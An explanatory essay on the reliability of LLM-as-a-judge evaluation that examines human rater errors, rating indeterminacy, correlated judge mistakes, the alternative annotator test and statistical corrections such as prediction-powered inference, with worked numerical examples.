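But people sometimes prefer an answer only because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by chatbots. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in them, and another rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

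In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbots to sound either cautious or assertive, without telling the raters. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Wording | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
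| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers rated the assertive answers the most accurate, while the researchers rated them the least accurate. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the differences within their column could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance in the normal and assertive rows. The researchers told the crowd workers to look facts up but paid them per pair of answers, so time spent searching lowered their hourly pay. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained raters with better incentives might do better.

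Defenders of the premise can reply that user preference still matters, because a chatbot that people dislike won't help them however accurate it is. This reply is good for tone or layout but weaker for factual errors, since someone who follows a wrong recipe would not have chosen it knowing about the mistake. The premise is easier to defend if it refers to what people would prefer once they knew about the errors. Ordinary votes measure that poorly, but evaluators can improve them by having raters look for specific errors before rating quality. When raters in the first experiment did this, their ratings followed those errors more closely.

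### When two verdicts are both reasonable

The evidence for the second premise is that, on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. Disagreements count as errors in both figures, although on many items two careful people can reach different verdicts and both be right. For example, raters may have to guess the context that determines whether a comment is toxic, and a long answer may be more helpful than a short one only if the reader has enough time.

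Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement figures are affected by rating indeterminacy, where a rater finds more than one verdict reasonable. Their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, was retitled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* in its final version. Most rating tasks force a rater to pick one verdict, which hides any others the rater would have accepted. The researchers recommend letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

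An invented example shows how a forced choice can mislead. Of 100 pairs of answers, 60 have a clear winner, which people always identify. On the other 40, either verdict is reasonable, and people forced to choose pick the longer answer 80% of the time.

| Judge | Errors on the 60 clear pairs | Choice on the other 40 | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Always the shorter answer | 68% |
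| B | 6 | Always the longer answer | 86% |

Two people would agree on 87% of the pairs. Measured by agreement, judge B is almost as good as a person and judge A is much worse, but only judge B ever gives a verdict that nobody could defend.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters could give only one answer per comment, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If raters would never have done so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, making the same decision as people on whether to allow a comment in 61% of cases. If they would have done so 30% of the time, Claude matched people in 55% of cases and Mistral Small in 84%. Someone choosing a judge by the usual agreement measure would still have picked Claude, although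 its match rate was about 34% lower than Mistral Small's.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption. Mistral Small matched people in 6% of cases under the first assumption and in 100% when the share was assumed to be 40%. We would expect this pattern from a judge that flags nearly every comment, so the study doesn't establish that Mistral was the better judge. It shows that forced choices alone cannot determine which judge is better.

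In GPT-4's defense, the problem may also make a judge look worse than it is, as happened to judge A. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings without it. MT-Bench had a tie button that could have served this purpose, but raters were told to use it sparingly.

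### From one rater to all of them

The third premise describes how an evaluator would check a new human rater. The new rater labels some items that others have already labelled, and joins the team if the new labels match the existing ones about as well as those match each other. It seems unfair to demand more of GPT-4.

GPT-4, however, would replace the whole team of human raters. People make partly different mistakes, which a majority vote can correct, while GPT-4 tends to repeat its own. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly prefers the wordier answer on 15 of 100 questions, and each person gets those 15 right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of three people would get about 1.6 of the 15 wrong on average. If GPT-4 replaced one of them, the panel would get 5.4 wrong on average, because a mistake by either remaining person would create a wrong majority. If GPT-4 cast all three votes,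 the panel would get all 15 wrong.

People's mistakes are not fully independent either. Many crowd workers favour long answers and trust confident ones, so hiring more of them cancels out only some of their errors. But GPT-4 has its own biases, such as favouring answers in a certain position or answers it wrote itself, and there is no second rater to offset them.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far a judge's repeated errors can distort model scores. If a judge agrees with the correct verdicts 85% of the time, its errors could all favour one model, raising its score by 15 points, and all count against another, lowering its score by 15 points. From the agreement rate alone, a developer can therefore trust the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. This is the worst case, and real errors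 usually cancel to some extent. But leading models are often only a few points apart, and guaranteeing the order of two models that differ by two points would require agreement above 99%.

The researchers also showed how a fairly accurate judge can distort a ranking. They used GPT-4's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as the answer key, although only 84% of them were right. They then graded Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical versions of it with some of its wrong answers corrected. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, because a version that corrected a mistake GPT-4 had also made no longer matched the key and lost a point. This effect completely reverses the ranking if the tested models are right on every question that the judge gets right.

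### The alternative annotator test

Whether a particular model can take a rater's place is partly a question that evaluators can test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose the following procedure:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person matches the remaining people better.
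3. The model's score is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's score is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Draws count for both.
4. The model beats the person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus an allowance, ε.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

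The allowance reflects how much money and effort the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

For example, suppose a model matches the other raters better than one person does on 15 of 100 items, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.80 and the person 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the model must score significantly above 0.65, which it does. With an allowance of 0.1, it must score significantly above 0.75, and 100 items are too few to show that. The same results could thus justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. A model that passes may be slightly worse than the person it replaces, as long as the savings justify the difference.

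The researchers ran the test on six models, not including the original GPT-4, using ten sets of human labels. The table shows the share of human raters that the two OpenAI models beat with a basic prompt. A model passes if its share is at least 0.5.

| Task | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two associated words are related | Crowd workers | 0.50 | 0 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.75 | 0.75 |
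| Better of two conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 | 0 |
| Framing of climate articles | Trained | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quality of news summaries | Experts | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | Trained | 0 | 0.67 |
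| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Each of the two models passed on six of the ten tasks, though not the same six. Adding four examples to the prompt was enough for GPT-4o mini to pass on the news summaries. MT-Bench, the source of the best-known evidence that GPT-4 can replace human raters, was the only collection on which no model passed with any prompt.

The MT-Bench failure does not prove that the models were worse than the raters. The researchers could use only 120 items, with about two raters each, so setting one rater aside usually left just one for comparison. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the items and the raters agreed with each other on 66%, ties included in both cases. Because the labels were few and noisy, the test may have been unable to detect that GPT-4o was good enough.

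A pass can also be misleading. In the news summaries, the experts gave 89% of the items the top mark for factual consistency. The small Mistral model passed on that quality because it also gave the top mark most of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top mark would pass. They propose giving more weight to the rarer marks. The results also depend on the size of the allowance, since nearly every model failed nearly everywhere when it was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3.

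A more recent version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works even if different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws small panels of human labels, swaps one label for the model's, and checks whether the panel's agreement falls. Models passed in about half of the cases, and the result depended most on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that researchers can rely on a model that passes to label the rest of their data. However, both tests compare the model with one person at a time. A model that passes can still make the same mistake throughout the remaining data, where there are no other raters to outvote it.

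### Correcting a win rate with human labels

A developer can use both human raters and a judge by having people label a small sample and using those labels to correct the judge's results. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most projects instead treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on rules of thumb, such as combining several prompts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two rates from the labelled sample. The true-win rate is how often the judge gives the model a win when people prefer the model's answer. The false-win rate is how often it gives the model a win when people prefer the baseline's answer. The judge's observed win rate is a mixture of the two:

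observed rate = true rate × true-win rate + (1 − true rate) × false-win rate

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, the share of questions on which people prefer the model:

true rate = (observed rate − false-win rate) / (true-win rate − false-win rate)

Suppose the judge gives a model a 60% win rate against a baseline. If it picks the model in 85% of the cases where people prefer the model (the true-win rate) and in 25% of the cases where people prefer the baseline (the false-win rate), the model's true win rate is (60 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 58%, close to the judge's figure. A second model also gets 60%, but it writes longer answers, which the judge favors. Its true-win rate is 90% and its false-win rate is 40%, so its true win rate is only (60 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 40%. The judge rates the two models as equal, although people prefer the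 first to the baseline and the baseline to the second.

A developer who measured the two rates on the first model and reused them for the second would put the second model at 58%, 18 points too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing rates between models and shows that the risk grows as the two rates get closer together. For example, with an observed rate of 55% and a true-win rate of 60%, the formula gives 50% if the false-win rate is 50%, but 67% if it is really 45%. When the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about what people prefer, and the formula divides by zero.

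The correction also needs many human labels. Suppose the judge compares 805 answers from the first model, and people label a separate random sample of 200 questions of the same kind. The corrected win rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The 200 human labels alone give a margin of about 7 points, so in this case the developer would do better to use only those labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

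Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the judge's win rate on a large set of questions and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a small set:

estimate = judge's win rate on the large set + (human win rate − judge's win rate on the small set)

For example, a model might have a win rate of 60% on 2,000 questions scored by the judge. On 200 other questions, its win rate is 55% according to people and 61% according to the judge. The judge's figure is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 6 = 54%. If the small set is a random sample, this correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause.

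The gain in precision can be small. If people and the judge disagree on 40 of the 200 questions, the margin of error falls from 6.9 points with the human labels alone to 6.5 points. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they follow the human ones less closely. With the best weight, the margin falls to 5.7 points, which human labels alone would match only with about 295 questions.

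Evaluators have begun to adapt the method to chatbot rankings. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied it to votes of the kind Chatbot Arena collects. Its judge, GPT-5.2, matched 68.34% of the human labels in a dataset that includes ties. The researchers trained a program to predict from the text where the judge and the voters would agree, so they could keep only the more useful verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to leaderboards where earlier votes determine which models to compare next.

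These methods correct a judge towards the human labels, so they reproduce any flaws in those labels. Guerdan and colleagues make this point about forced choices. It also applies when raters overlook errors in confident answers. If the judge noticed those errors, the correction would move its win rate in the wrong direction.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any correction of this kind can reduce the need for human labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of labels saved is at most the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, so saving half of the labels requires a correlation of about 0.71.

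The next table applies this rule to three cases. In the first two, wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally often in both directions.

| Case | Agreement | Correlation | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on MT-Bench, without ties | 85% | 0.70 | 49% |
| Two closely matched models | 70% | 0.40 | 16% |
| A strong model on questions with right answers | 85% | 0.33 | 11% |

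In the third case, the tested model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades those answers against its own, of which only 85 are correct. The judge accepts 5 of the model's 10 wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, and it rejects 10 of the 90 right ones, so two thirds of its rejections are wrong. Agreement is still 85%, because most answers are right and the judge accepts most of them, but its verdicts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

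Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the reduction was usually smaller, and it exceeded half only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

The judge is therefore least useful for evaluating a new model that may be better than any existing judge, which is also where human labels are hardest to get. It is more useful to developers of small models, who can use a judge far stronger than the model they are testing. Even a saving of a third is worthwhile when the labels come from doctors or lawyers.

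### Quick comparisons during development

The more cautious defenders of LLM judges argue that developers need far more comparisons than people could ever make, not that LLMs can replace people everywhere. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of evaluations that run continuously while a model is in training, and adds that disagreement between human raters makes their results hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models on the work of business executives, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks, but reports that a second group of experts would have produced different numbers and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

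*AlpacaEval* recommends using its GPT-4 judge during development but not for release decisions, because the benchmark's instructions may not represent advanced uses, the judge may favour style over facts, and a win rate does not measure the harm a model could do. It also tells developers to check the judge against human labels on their own instructions.

The prices in its documentation show why this division of labour is attractive. Comparing 50 versions of a chatbot with the baseline on all 805 instructions would have cost about $550 with GPT-4 and $12,000 with crowd workers. Having one crowd worker check each of the final version's 805 comparisons would have added about $240.

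Using a judge during development is risky because the versions being compared are usually similar, and judges are least reliable when differences are small. Picking the highest score out of 50 also favours the version that benefits most from the judge's biases. Discarding a slightly better version may do little harm, but only if people later compare the chosen version with the one already in use. If the new version has merely become wordier, raters who check the facts then have a chance to notice before its users do.
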